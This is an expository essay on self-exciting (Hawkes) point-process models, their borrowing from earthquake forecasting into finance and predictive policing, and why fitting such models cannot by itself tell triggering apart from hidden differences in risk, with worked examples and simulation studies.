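# Borrowed statistical models that fit the data but misstate the cause

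## Self-exciting models and how they spread from earthquakes to markets and crime

A self-exciting model is a statistical model of events that come in bursts. Each event raises the expected rate of further events, and this effect fades over time. Seismologists use these models to describe and forecast aftershocks. Researchers in finance have fitted them to trades and price changes, and mathematicians working with criminologists have fitted them to burglaries and gang violence. The models often fit well, but a good fit does not by itself establish what causes the events, and people who act on the model, such as police commanders or market regulators, often need to know the cause.

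In 2012 the Californian company PredPol began selling a program that showed police officers a map of the small areas where crimes such as burglary were most likely to happen next. The company kept its source code secret, but Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, traced the method to published work by the mathematicians behind the company. They had taken their inspiration from an algorithm by the French seismologist David Marsan, who had used it to study how one earthquake sets off others.

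*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a self-exciting model that police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, tried out. A program divided each police division into boxes of 150 by 150 metres. At four every morning it used the past 365 days of crime reports to compute an expected crime rate for every box, then put the twenty boxes with the highest rates on the patrol map. A box ranked high if it had had a lot of crime over the year. A crime in the last few days raised its rate further, by an amount that shrank each day. Mohler and colleagues call this an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, the name seismologists use for their self-exciting model of earthquakes.

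### The formula and the family tree

An event record is a list of times, and often of places and sizes, of events such as earthquakes, price changes or reported burglaries. From the record so far, a self-exciting model gives the intensity: the expected rate of events at a given moment, given everything that has happened up to then. The statistician Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, introduced the formula, and many people now call the model a Hawkes process. In today's notation it reads

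λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ), with the sum running over all events at times tᵢ before t.

Here λ(t) is the intensity at time t. The background rate, μ, is the part that does not depend on earlier events. The kernel, g, is the extra rate that a past event still contributes after a given time, and the sum runs over all past events in the record. The model assumes that these contributions add, so two burglaries last week raise the rate by the total of what each would have added alone. Benbouzid notes that without this assumption the computation would be too hard for the method to be practical. When the data include locations, μ varies over the map and g also falls off with distance. When they include sizes, as earthquake data do, bigger events have bigger kernels.

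In an invented example, one box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year. The kernel has the shape that Mohler and colleagues used in the police trials, a jump followed by exponential decay: g(s) = 0.5 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1s), with s in days. A burglary immediately raises the box's intensity from 0.02 to 0.07. The intensity falls to about 0.045 after a week and is nearly back to 0.02 after a month. If a second burglary happens in the meantime, it adds another 0.05.

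The total area under the kernel is the branching ratio, n, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. In this example n is 0.5. An n of 0 means no triggering, and 1 is the critical value.

The reason is easier to see if the same model is described as a family tree. Background events occur at random over time, at the constant rate μ. Each produces a random number of direct offspring, n on average, at delays that follow the kernel. Each offspring produces its own offspring by the same rule, until every family dies out. The event times alone, without the tree, are statistically the same as times generated from the intensity formula. Hawkes and David Oakes proved this in 1974, and *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) recounts the result.

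Suppose the background rate μ is 2 events a day and the branching ratio n is 0.5. The 2 background events have on average 1 direct offspring between them, the next generation averages 0.5 events, the one after that 0.25, and the sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … comes to 4. Hawkes's paper already gives the general formula for the average rate, μ/(1 − n), which here is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 events a day. Two of the four are background events and two are offspring. For any n below 1, offspring make up a share n of the total, which is why some researchers read the branching ratio directly as a percentage.

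Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, derive from the same series that an event has n/(1 − n) descendants on average, counting all generations. This average rises from one at n = 0.5 to nine at n = 0.9, where the same 2 background events a day lead to an average total of 20 events a day. At n = 1 each generation is on average as large as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the formula gives no steady average rate.

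Researchers can't observe the tree in a real record, so they infer it as a set of probabilities, a procedure that seismologists call stochastic declustering. Suppose, using the invented numbers in the box, that a second burglary happens a week after the first. The intensity at that moment is about 0.045, of which 0.02 is background, so the second burglary has a probability of about 45% of being a background event and about 55% of being the offspring of the first. Mohler, Short and colleagues note in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* that this calculation assumes the model is correct. That is a large assumption, because the procedure divides every event between the background and the earlier events in the record. If the second burglary happened because a gang had moved into the area that month, the procedure would still attribute it to those two sources.

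### From a mathematical exercise to a common tool

Hawkes devised the self-exciting model for purely mathematical reasons, as *Hawkes過程の個人史* (Hawkes and Chen, 2021), a personal history of the model, explains. Some papers, including *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015), say instead that he devised it for earthquakes. His 1971 paper suggests epidemics, computer failures and the firing of neurons as possible uses, but doesn't mention earthquakes. Hawkes turned to earthquakes because he thought that a doctoral student, L. Adamopoulos, ought to do something practical. Their joint 1973 paper was the first practical use of the model. Hawkes judged it not an especially good paper, since they knew very little about earthquakes, but seismologists saw possibilities in it.

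Seismologists could add a kernel, the Omori law. They had known since the 1890s that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the time since the main earthquake. The modified Omori law gives the rate as K/(t + c)^p, where K, c and p are constants that researchers estimate from the record. This decay is far slower than an exponential one, and aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. In 1988 Yosihiko Ogata combined the modified Omori law with the Gutenberg–Richter law, which describes how common earthquakes of each magnitude are, to produce the model that seismologists later named ETAS.

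Ogata's paper also supplied the standard way of checking such a model, which Peng (2017) explains step by step in *Deep Dive*. Ogata fitted the model to 483 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more between 1885 and 1980, then rescaled the time axis, stretching the periods when the fitted rate of earthquakes was high and shrinking the quiet ones. If the model has captured the pattern, the rescaling removes the bursts and leaves a perfectly random stream averaging one event per unit of time, which many statistical tests can check for. This is a goodness-of-fit test, a check of whether the data look like typical output of the fitted model. The earthquake data passed all but one of the checks, and Ogata traced the failure to an unusual swarm of earthquakes in 1938. Without the swarm, the rescaled record looked random.

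For about thirty years, few people other than seismologists paid attention to Hawkes's 1971 paper. It collected fewer than 100 citations up to 2000 and more than 2,400 between 2001 and 2024, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary *Alan Hawkes* (2024), which lists finance among the reasons for the increase. Electronic exchanges had begun to produce records in which trades arrive in bunches, milliseconds apart, and economists wanted a model that worked in continuous time. Bacry and colleagues credit Clive Bowsher with the pioneering study, which modelled trades and price changes on the New York Stock Exchange together, so that each could raise the rate of the other. Hawkes had by then spent decades studying the tiny electrical currents that run through cell membranes. He came back to the model only in 2012, after Jing Chen, a finance lecturer at the same university,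 argued that it had become a hot topic in her field.

In 2011, Mohler and colleagues applied a self-exciting model to burglary. They began by plotting the times between pairs of earthquakes less than 110 kilometres apart in Southern California, and between pairs of burglaries less than 200 metres apart in the San Fernando Valley. Both graphs spike at short times. Criminologists had already found that a burgled house and its neighbours run a higher risk for some time afterwards, which they attributed partly to burglars returning to places they know. Seismologists had taken decades to settle on a shape for their kernel. To avoid a similar delay, Mohler and colleagues estimated the shape from the data, using a method adapted from Marsan and others. The fitted model predicted more of the next day's burglaries than an existing type of hotspot map did.

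### One equation, three readings

The formula is the same in all three fields, but people take its parts to stand for quite different things.

| Field | Background | Kernel | n | If one event had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Earthquakes due to the slow movement of the plates | Aftershocks, dying away over days to years | Average number of direct aftershocks per earthquake | Its aftershocks would not have happened either |
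| Markets | Price changes due to news from outside | Traders and programs reacting to earlier price changes | Share of price changes that the market itself produces | The reactions to it would be gone as well |
| Burglary | Lasting features of a place, and the season or weekday | Burglars coming back to the same house or street | Average number of direct follow-up burglaries | The follow-up burglaries would be gone too |

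The last column matters most to anyone who wants to act, but it follows only if the kernel describes triggering, meaning that one event causes others, so preventing it would prevent them. If so, with n = 0.5, a patrol that prevents one burglary prevents two on average, the burglary itself and one descendant.

The record directly shows that events cluster in time or space, whatever the cause. Triggering can cause clustering, but so can heterogeneity, meaning differences in the underlying rate between places, people or periods. A street whose back doors all have poor locks will have more burglaries than the next street all year round, and a map will show a cluster there even if no burglary has any effect on another. In that case, preventing one burglary would not prevent any others. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) show in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* that differences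 between places and patterns over time are generally confounded in crime data, so an analysis of either has to account for the other. In some cases triggering and heterogeneity produce records with exactly the same statistical properties.

The mechanism is the process that produces the events, and we identify it by what would change if someone altered part of it. By this standard, even if repeat offenders plausibly explain a cluster of burglaries, one burglary may not have triggered the next. Mohler and colleagues, in the 2011 paper, attributed a spike in their burglary kernel at one to two days mostly to crime sprees, in which the same burglar visits several neighbouring houses within minutes or days. If such a burglar sets out one evening to rob five houses, the burglaries will fall close together, and the model will count most of them as descendants of the first. Yet a better lock on the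 first door would probably leave the other four houses at the same risk, because the burglar had already planned to rob them, whereas arresting the burglar would protect them.

A similar problem arises in markets, where a large investor who wants to buy a million shares usually splits the order into many small ones to avoid pushing up the price. The small orders arrive in a long sequence, and a self-exciting model fitted to the trades will treat the early ones as triggering the later ones. Bacry and colleagues think this splitting probably explains why the kernels in financial data decay so slowly, although they add that the idea still lacked quantitative support. If one small order were cancelled, the investor would presumably just place it again. The branching ratio would be the same whether the trades came from such a plan or from traders copying one another, but a regulator who wanted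 to calm the market would need to know which.

### What travels with a borrowed model

Philosophers of science have studied how equations like this one move between fields. Paul Humphreys calls such equations computational templates, meaning mathematical forms that people know how to solve and that scientists in unrelated subjects can fill with their own content. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers use the term model templates, which also covers the general idea that comes with the mathematics. In self-exciting models, that idea is that one event makes further events more likely. A field that borrows the template tends to take on an interpretation and some habits of testing along with the equation.

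The equation has spread so easily partly because it is easy to compute with, and this has shaped which version people use. The exponential kernel is by far the most common in the literature, which Laub and colleagues attribute to convenience. With exponential decay, the current intensity summarizes the whole past, so a computer can fit the model in a single pass through the record. Other kernels generally need a calculation for every pair of events. Seismologists have still kept their slow power-law decay because over a century of aftershock data supports it. The police trials in Los Angeles and Kent used the exponential kernel, but nothing about burglary requires that shape, and a good fit would be weak evidence about how long burglars stay interested in a street.

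The causal interpretation spreads through the model's vocabulary of parents, offspring, aftershocks and self-excitation. In the mathematics, an offspring is by definition an event generated by a parent. Bacry and colleagues, in a passage headed "Causality", derive the average rate of events of one type that have an ancestor of another type. The derivation is correct for events that the model generates, but for real trades it gives a causal answer only if the causal assumption is true. Seismologists have physical grounds for that assumption, since an earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults. Those grounds do not apply to burglary, so criminologists have had to find their own in what is known about burglars' habits. But as Benbouzid notes, they had two explanations for repeat burglaries before the earthquake model arrived, that the first burglary raises the risk of the next and that it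 merely reveals a risk that was there all along.

When self-exciting models spread to new fields, the habit of testing them seems to carry over least. Benbouzid asked Marsan to run the seismological algorithm on open crime data from Chicago, which the PredPol researchers had also used. Marsan found that triggering explained only 1.7% of the events in the best model, and doubted that it could beat a simple hotspot map. The burglaries of 2015 also had a different pattern from those of 2014, and Marsan's instinct was to ask the Chicago police what had changed. George Mohler, lead author of the crime papers, replied that branching ratios ranged from 0 to 0.5 depending on the city and the type of crime, that Marsan's model might have too many parameters, and that a background rate that varies over time can handle some of the drift.

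Marsan and the PredPol mathematicians used nearly the same model for different purposes. Marsan cares about the shape of the kernel because it gives clues about how one earthquake sets off another. The PredPol mathematicians scored the model by the share of crimes that fell inside the areas it flagged. That is a sensible test for a tool that directs patrols. But a model can score well with the wrong mechanism, for instance by treating crimes on a street that always has many as aftershocks of one another, so the score is a poor test of whether preventing one burglary prevents the next.

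The borrowed equation also has no term for intervention. Mohler and colleagues write that a sequence of "aftershock" crimes either dies out by itself or ends when the police intervene, and that the model does not account for the police. Nobody can stop an aftershock, so an earthquake model doesn't need such a term, but a model that directs patrols does, because the patrols may change the record it learns from the next morning.

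The same question is harder to answer for foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks with little or no further training. The best-known are the language models behind chatbots. Someone who gives one a list of burglaries or trades and asks for a forecast is also borrowing a model from elsewhere, but this model has no short formula with a labelled background rate and kernel, and its billions of learned numbers have no stated interpretation that a criminologist could dispute. Its training does give it an inductive bias, which is a tendency to settle on certain kinds of function when the data fit several. If most of the bursts in its training data came from triggering, it may continue a new burst as though triggering caused that one too, and its forecasts may be good whether or not that is true. Users often judge such models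 by forecast accuracy, as the PredPol mathematicians judged theirs, but accurate forecasts do not show what would happen if someone prevented one of the events.

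## Why different causes can leave identical event records

Statisticians met this problem half a century before Hawkes wrote down his model. Accident counts from British munitions factories during the First World War showed that a few workers had far more accidents than the rest. An accident might make the next one more likely, for instance by leaving the worker hurt or nervous, or some workers might have run a higher risk from the start. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, described both possibilities, said both were no doubt at work, and looked for a way to recognize them in the counts.

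They began with the case in which every worker runs the same constant risk. The counts should then follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent events at a steady rate produce. For nearly 650 women who made six-inch shells, it failed badly:

| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Expected if all run the same risk | Expected if risks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
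| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

For the last column, Greenwood and Yule assumed that each woman had her own constant accident rate and that these rates followed a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers with two adjustable constants. They chose it because it made the arithmetic easy, and admitted that endless other skewed curves would have met the requirements. They also solved the version in which each accident changes the risk of the next, but its formulas took too much work to use routinely.

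One older method treated accidents as balls falling into pigeonholes, and a variant of it made a worker's second accident more likely by making everyone else's less likely. Greenwood and Yule thought this variant absurd as an account of accidents, but it fitted the counts from one shell workshop well. They wrote that "we should not regard the result as any substantiation of the theoretical basis".

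The mathematician William Feller returned to the distinction in 1943, and statisticians came to speak of true contagion, where one event causes others, and apparent contagion, where people or places merely differ. In work on self-exciting models, these are called triggering and heterogeneity, respectively.

### Two causes with one formula

In one case the two causes produce identical event records, and the proof is short. Suppose each household has a fixed burglary rate λ, and these rates follow a gamma distribution across households with constants a and b. The share of households with rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and the average rate is a/b.

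Nobody can see a household's λ, only its burglaries. If the rate is λ, the probability of N burglaries at particular moments during a time t is proportional to λ^N e^(−λt). Multiplying the two expressions shows how common each λ is among households with that record:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^N e^(−λt) = λ^(a+N−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + N in place of a and b + t in place of b. The average rate among these households is therefore

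(a + N)/(b + t).

Each past burglary raises this expected rate by 1/(b + t), although no burglary has changed any household's underlying risk. A burglary is only evidence that the household was at high risk all along.

Now suppose that all households are alike and start at the rate a/b, and that each burglary raises a household's risk, so that a household with N burglaries by time t has the rate (a + N)/(b + t). This is contagion. The formula is the same as for the town where households differ from the start, and the rate at each moment, given the past, fixes the probability of every possible record. Both kinds of town therefore produce every record with the same probability. For example, the chance that a household has no burglary up to time t is (b/(b + t))^a in both. More households or more years of data would not help tell the two apart.

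With a = 2 and b = 1, and time in years, a household with 3 burglaries in its first year has an expected rate of (2 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2.5 a year. Suppose a passing patrol had stopped one of the three and changed nothing else. Under contagion the expected rate falls to (2 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 2.0, but under heterogeneity it stays at 2.5, because the house is as easy to burgle as before. Across a thousand such households, the expected total for the following year is 2,000 burglaries under contagion and 2,500 under heterogeneity. An analyst who saw only the crime reports would count two burglaries per household and forecast 2,000 in both cases.

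Philipson's *Note on the Application of Compound Poisson Processes* discusses the same equivalence for accident and sickness insurance, following a 1940 dissertation by Ove Lundberg. Philipson reports that another researcher, Hofmann, had called the formula's compatibility with both readings a drawback. Philipson considered it an advantage, since the formula describes the claims well whichever reading is true. That is reasonable for an insurer, who needs to forecast next year's claims and does not plan to prevent any particular accident.

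Few criminologists would propose the kind of contagion in this example. With b = 1, each past burglary adds 0.5 to the rate at the end of the first year but only 0.1 at the end of the ninth, and a burglary from eight years ago counts for as much as one from last week. A self-exciting model instead has a fixed kernel, so a burglary adds the same amount whenever it happens, and its effect fades with its own age. If triggering works like that, burglaries at one house will bunch together in time, whereas a constant rate scatters them evenly over the years. Long records for each house could then be used to tell the two apart, but only because assuming a fixed kernel rules out beforehand the kind of contagion that would look the same as a constant rate.

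Actuaries could test whether a person's accidents were spread evenly over time. If the person's accident rate is constant, each accident is equally likely to fall in any month of the period. According to Philipson, Hofmann's accident records passed such a test, while part of Lundberg's sickness insurance records failed it. But records are just as likely to pass under the weakening contagion as under fixed differences between people.

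### When the hidden differences change over time

The same question arises in employment data. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, starts from the observation that people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. If unemployment itself raises that risk, for instance because people lose experience, a short-term jobs programme also lowers unemployment in the long run. If the cause is instead that some people were always at higher risk, the programme has no such lasting effect. Heckman calls the causal effect "true state dependence". When unmeasured differences between people produce the same pattern, he calls it "spurious state dependence".

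Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. In each period, each person draws a ball and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event happens. If all urns have the same unchanging contents, a person's past draws don't help predict the next one. If the mixtures differ between people but stay fixed, past draws help predict future draws because they are evidence of a person's mixture, but they don't affect future draws. Under true state dependence, a person's urn gains red balls whenever they draw red.

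A researcher with enough individual histories could use the order of draws to tell whether the urns change. If an urn starts with one red and one black ball and gains a red ball after every red draw, the probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of black, red, red is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6. If the urns never changed, the two orders would be equally likely. Heckman credits *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (Bates and Neyman, 1952) with showing that detecting the difference requires such histories, not just totals per person.

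They are not always sufficient either. If the urn also gains a black ball after every black draw, the probability of black, red, red becomes 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, the same as for red, red, black. Every order of the same number of red and black draws is then equally likely, and the draws match those from unchanging urns whose shares of red are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Like the growing t in (a + N)/(b + t), the extra black balls lower the risk after each quiet period.

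Heckman's last urn matters most for self-exciting models. All urns start alike, and after each draw someone replaces a random portion of the balls, regardless of the colour drawn. Past draws still help predict the next one, but older draws help less. The draws have no causal effect on each other, yet the pattern looks like an effect that fades over time, which is what the kernel in a self-exciting model describes.

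The invented box with a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day and the kernel 0.5 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1s) averages 0.04 burglaries a day. By a formula in Hawkes's 1971 paper, the covariance between its burglary rates at two moments τ days apart is 0.003 × e^(−0.05τ). Suppose a second box has no triggering. A crew of burglars comes and goes at random, staying for 31 days on average and leaving for 57 or 58. Burglaries happen at a steady 0.115 a day while the crew is there and stop while it is away. This box also averages 0.04 burglaries a day, and its covariance is also 0.003 × e^(−0.05τ).

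So a graph of the time gaps between all pairs of burglaries would have the same expected shape in both boxes, including the spike at short gaps. Reinhart and Greenhouse's predecessors first argued for a self-exciting model of burglary with this kind of graph. One subtle difference between the records is that three burglaries in quick succession push the intensity of the self-exciting box to about 0.17, which the box with the crew never reaches. But each box has only about 15 burglaries a year, so it could take a very long record to notice. Preventing one burglary reduces the total by two on average in the self-exciting box and by one in the box with the crew.

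Hawkes knew of this problem from the start. His 1971 paper includes a self-exciting process with the same average rate and covariances as a doubly stochastic process, whose rate varies at random without regard to the events. In the early 1960s, the statistician Bartlett had already shown that the sampling theory for doubly stochastic processes, which describes how far estimates from a finite record may stray, also holds for a class of clustering processes. Hawkes adds that Bartlett had found a two-dimensional clustering process identical to a doubly stochastic one, and that David Vere-Jones had given a similar example in one dimension. In the usual example of this kind, unseen centres each produce a random number of events nearby, which gives the same probabilities as a process in which each centre raises the rate around it.

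### Boost and flag

Criminologists call their two explanations of repeat burglary boost and flag: a burglary either boosts the risk or merely flags a house whose risk was high anyway. Reinhart and Greenhouse draw on a 2008 paper by Shane Johnson for these terms and set them out in a causal diagram. In a simplified form, with arrows that run from cause to effect, the two theories look like this:

```
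Boost:  burglary in May  →  burglary in June
Flag:   burglary in May  ←  poor locks  →  burglary in June
```

A burglary in May can predict one in June either because the first raises the risk of the second (a boost) or because lasting features of the street, such as poor locks, raise the risk in both months (a flag). Preventing the May burglary reduces the risk in June only if there is a boost, while better locks help in both months if there is a flag. Both explanations can be true at once, and Reinhart and Greenhouse's diagram includes both. When both are true, an analyst who leaves out the locks will attribute their effect to the boost, and one who leaves out the boost will attribute its effect to the locks or some other feature of the street. Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations show both errors.

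Johnson compared the two theories by simulating burglaries in a virtual town with and without a boost. The version with a boost resembled real burglary records much more closely, which is some evidence for boosting. However, Reinhart and Greenhouse point out that being able to tell particular simulations apart does not mean the two effects can be separated in general. Johnson's result counts against the flag-only town he simulated, but a town without a boost where crews come and go might also have matched the records.

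### What it means for a model to call an event "triggered"

The probabilities that stochastic declustering assigns to events hold only if the fitted model is right. In the household example, a household with 3 burglaries in its first year has a rate of 2.5. Under contagion, this is a baseline of 2/(1 + 1) = 1.0 plus 0.5 for each earlier burglary. If a fourth burglary then happens, the probability that an earlier one triggered it is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, under the contagion model and 0% under the heterogeneity model. The two models fit every record equally well, so no amount of data could favour either figure.

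The usual fitting method can make such probabilities look like findings. It starts with a guessed background rate and kernel, calculates each event's probability of being triggered, uses these probabilities to improve the background rate and kernel, and repeats until nothing changes. Every round uses the same record and assumes the same form of model. Seismologists also draw many random family trees of events from the final probabilities to see which features persist, but this measures only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right.

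Events missing from the edges of the record cause a further error. If a burglary just before the record starts, or just outside the map, triggers one inside, the first burglary is missing from the data, so the model will tend to count the second as background (not triggered by an earlier event). Reinhart warns that this biases estimates of the branching ratio, the average number of events each event directly triggers, downward, whereas leaving risk factors out of the model tends to bias them upward.

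### What it takes to tell the causes apart

Researchers can separate triggering from heterogeneity if they are willing to assume something more or collect something more, and each option has a price.

The simplest way to separate triggering from a shared cause is to assume that the background rate of events changes slowly. Loeffler and Flaxman (2016), in *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, did this with gunshots recorded by microphones in Washington, D.C. They smoothed the background over 1.6 kilometres and 14 days, so tighter clusters counted as triggering. But under this assumption, any shared cause that acts quickly also looks like triggering. People fire guns into the air around New Year and the Fourth of July, and shots near those dates made up more than a third of the total. With the holidays removed, the model estimated that each shooting triggered 0.13 others on average. With them included,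 the estimate rose to 0.43.

Loeffler and Flaxman could remove this outside shock because they knew its date from the calendar. A known date also lets researchers check whether the model wrongly attributes the shock's effect to triggering. But a feud or a street party has no fixed date, so researchers have to learn of it before they can remove its effect.

Another option is to measure the risk factors. Earlier models estimated the background crime rate from the crimes themselves, but Reinhart and Greenhouse based it on features of each small area of the city. This also solved a technical problem. When a model estimates both the background and the triggering from the same crimes, many combinations of the two fit about equally well, and an earlier version had needed an arbitrary restriction to give a usable answer. However, the method can only allow for factors that someone has measured, and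 the data are rarely detailed enough to show that a particular house has a faulty back door in a given month. Reinhart and Greenhouse conclude that unmeasured factors make any such model inherently hard to interpret.

If the differences are between people, researchers can give each person a separate background rate. Heckman recommends this and warns that using one rate for everyone will overstate state dependence, the effect of past events on later ones. In Heckman's data on married women, methods that handled the differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work on present work, although a real effect seemed to remain for women past their childbearing years. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) applies the same idea to self-exciting models, giving each patient an individual background rate while also letting each seizure raise the rate of further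 ones. Estimating separate rates requires many events per person, and it can still fail if a person's risk drifts. Heckman found that the unmeasured differences between women faded over time, whereas earlier work had assumed they were permanent.

Researchers can also let the background rate vary at random. George Mohler did so in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013), because earlier studies had modelled either contagion or such fluctuations but not both, and he concluded that both mattered. Laub and colleagues describe another version, which adds outside shocks that arrive at random and raise the intensity as events do. The effect of a shock fades at the same speed as the effect of an event, so the two differ mainly in that events appear in the record and shocks do not. The answer from any of these models depends on the form the researcher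 chose for the fluctuations. If real crews come and go more abruptly than the model allows, it will count some of their burglaries as triggered.

Researchers can test whether burglaries trigger one another by preventing some and checking whether later ones disappear too. Ideally, they choose at random which burglaries to prevent, so that the households with a prevented burglary do not differ systematically from the others. This requires money and police cooperation, and the intervention must stop the burglary without changing the risk in any other way. New locks make a house safer whether or not burglaries trigger one another, and an arrest removes a burglar who might have robbed five more houses either way. A patrol may frighten burglars off the street for a week. A randomized trial of patrols can therefore show that patrols reduce crime, which may be all a police chief needs to know, without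 showing that the prevented burglaries would have triggered others.

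## Simulations in which the true cause is known

Researchers can simulate events using a rule they choose, so they know the true cause. They fit a self-exciting model to the simulated record as though it were real, then compare the estimated branching ratio with the true one. Most studies repeat this about a hundred times with new random numbers, so that one unusual record has little effect on the result.

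The program can generate triggered events by adding one generation of offspring after another until a generation is empty. It generates events without triggering by scattering independent events, perhaps at a higher rate on some days or streets than on others. The fit normally uses maximum likelihood, which searches for the background rate, branching ratio and kernel that would have made the whole record most probable. This favours an intensity that is high when events happened and low in between.

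A simulation shows what the fitting method would report if the world worked in a particular way, but not whether the world does work that way. Simulations are therefore better at undermining an inference than at confirming one. If a simulated record without any triggering yields a branching ratio of 0.8, then a ratio of 0.8 from a real record can't by itself prove triggering.

### An example worked by hand

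Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate the ratio from two numbers: the mean and the variance of the number of events in windows of equal length, such as days. Independent events at a steady rate give Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. Triggering adds variance because events come in families, so a window that contains one member tends to contain its relatives too. If the windows are long compared with the time over which events affect one another, a formula that goes back to Hawkes gives

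variance / mean = 1/(1 − n)², and therefore n = 1 − √(mean/variance).

The variance is four times the mean at n = 0.5 and a hundred times the mean at n = 0.9. Hardiman and Bouchaud tested the formula on simulated self-exciting records, and its estimates were close to the true ratios. They were slightly low, especially for large n, because the windows split some families.

The approximation estimates the share of events triggered by earlier ones as 1 − √(mean/variance) of the event counts. It is called model-independent because it requires no guess about the shape of the kernel, but it still assumes that the background rate is constant and that all extra variance comes from triggering. Suppose instead that nothing triggers anything. Independent events arrive at an average of 50 a day on a randomly chosen half of the days and 150 a day on the other half, so the overall mean is 100. Random variation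 within days contributes an average variance of 100. The rate is always 50 above or below the mean, which adds 50² = 2,500. The total variance is 2,600, so the estimate is 1 − √(100/2,600), or about 0.80, which would wrongly imply that earlier events triggered 80% of the record.

When events are numerous, much smaller differences between days are enough to produce a high estimate of n. If the daily rate varies around its mean m with a standard deviation of c × m, the same calculation gives n = 1 − 1/√(1 + c²m). If each day's rate is either 90 or 110 events, chosen at random, the estimate is 0.29. With the same 10% variation around a mean of 4,000 events a day, it is 0.84.

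Changing the window length would not expose the error. With one-hour windows, the estimate for the days of 50 and 150 events falls from 0.80 to 0.30, but estimates from a truly self-exciting record also fall as windows get shorter, because short windows miss part of each family. The formula also can't separate the two invented boxes from the previous section. With long windows it gives 0.5 for both, which is correct for the self-exciting box, but the true ratio is 0 for the box where a crew of burglars comes and goes.

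### Independent events that look self-exciting

In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette ran this kind of experiment with full maximum-likelihood fits, in response to a claim that financial markets always operate close to n = 1. They used records of the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract on an index of large American companies, and counted each change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices as an event. In early 2002 there were about 4,000 events a day, and within a typical two-month period the busiest days had two to five times as many as the quietest.

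For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, Filimonov and Sornette generated independent events at a constant rate set by the real number of events that day. They joined the days into two-month records, as the study they were criticizing had done with real data, and fitted a self-exciting model to each record. The true branching ratio was 0, but the estimates were around 1 for almost the whole period. Some of the excess came from days with very little trading, such as early market closes. Without those days, the estimates were still above 0.8, and close to 1 after 2007.

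The fitted model has a single background rate for the whole two months, so only past events can raise its intensity on a busy day. To keep the intensity high all day, the kernel has to be long, and to produce large differences between days, n has to be close to 1. When Filimonov and Sornette added mild triggering, with n = 0.3 and a kernel that faded over about ten seconds, the estimate of n often exceeded 1. The fitted kernel also decayed very slowly, roughly as 1/t^1.1 to 1/t^1.3, much like the kernel that the study they were criticizing had reported for the real market. The differences between days had produced this distinctive kernel, which someone might mistake for evidence of a real mechanism.

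They also generated pairs of self-exciting records and joined each pair end to end:

| First record | Second record | Estimate for the joined record |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 | n = 0.3, same background rate | 0.8 |
| n = 0.5 | n = 0.2, same background rate | 1.0 |
| n = 0.5 | n = 0.5, background rate differs by 40% | 0.9 |
| n = 0.5 | n = 0.5, background rate differs by 60% | 1.0 |

In these simulations, the estimate for a joined record with ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 was never below 0.5, because the change of rate in the middle was fitted as extra clustering.

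The way exchanges publish their data can cause the same error. An exchange sends its updates in packets, and the company that collects the data stamps each event with the time its packet arrived, not the time the event happened. Analysts often spread events with the same timestamp at random within the millisecond. Filimonov and Sornette generated independent events at seven per second, grouped them into one packet per second and spread each packet over a millisecond. The estimated ratio n was about 0.86, although the true ratio for independent events is 0. The estimate was the same when the true ratio was 0.5. This happens because the fit treats each packet of about seven events as one family. The average family has 1/(1 − n) members, and setting this equal to 7 gives n = 0.857. The error shrank when they spread the events over a longer interval.

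Unusually long pauses also distort the estimated ratio, though only for some kernels. In records with a true ratio of 0.7, Filimonov and Sornette replaced 1% of the gaps between events with pauses twice as long as the longest gap in the record. A fit with a slow power-law kernel then estimated the ratio at 0.98, while a fit with an exponential kernel stayed near 0.7.

In all these cases the background was irregular in a way the fitted model did not allow. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) isolates the effect by simulating background events that arrive in bunches. When the true ratio was 0.5, the ordinary fit's median estimate was 0.17 too high with an exponential kernel and 0.31 too high with the kind of kernel seismologists use.

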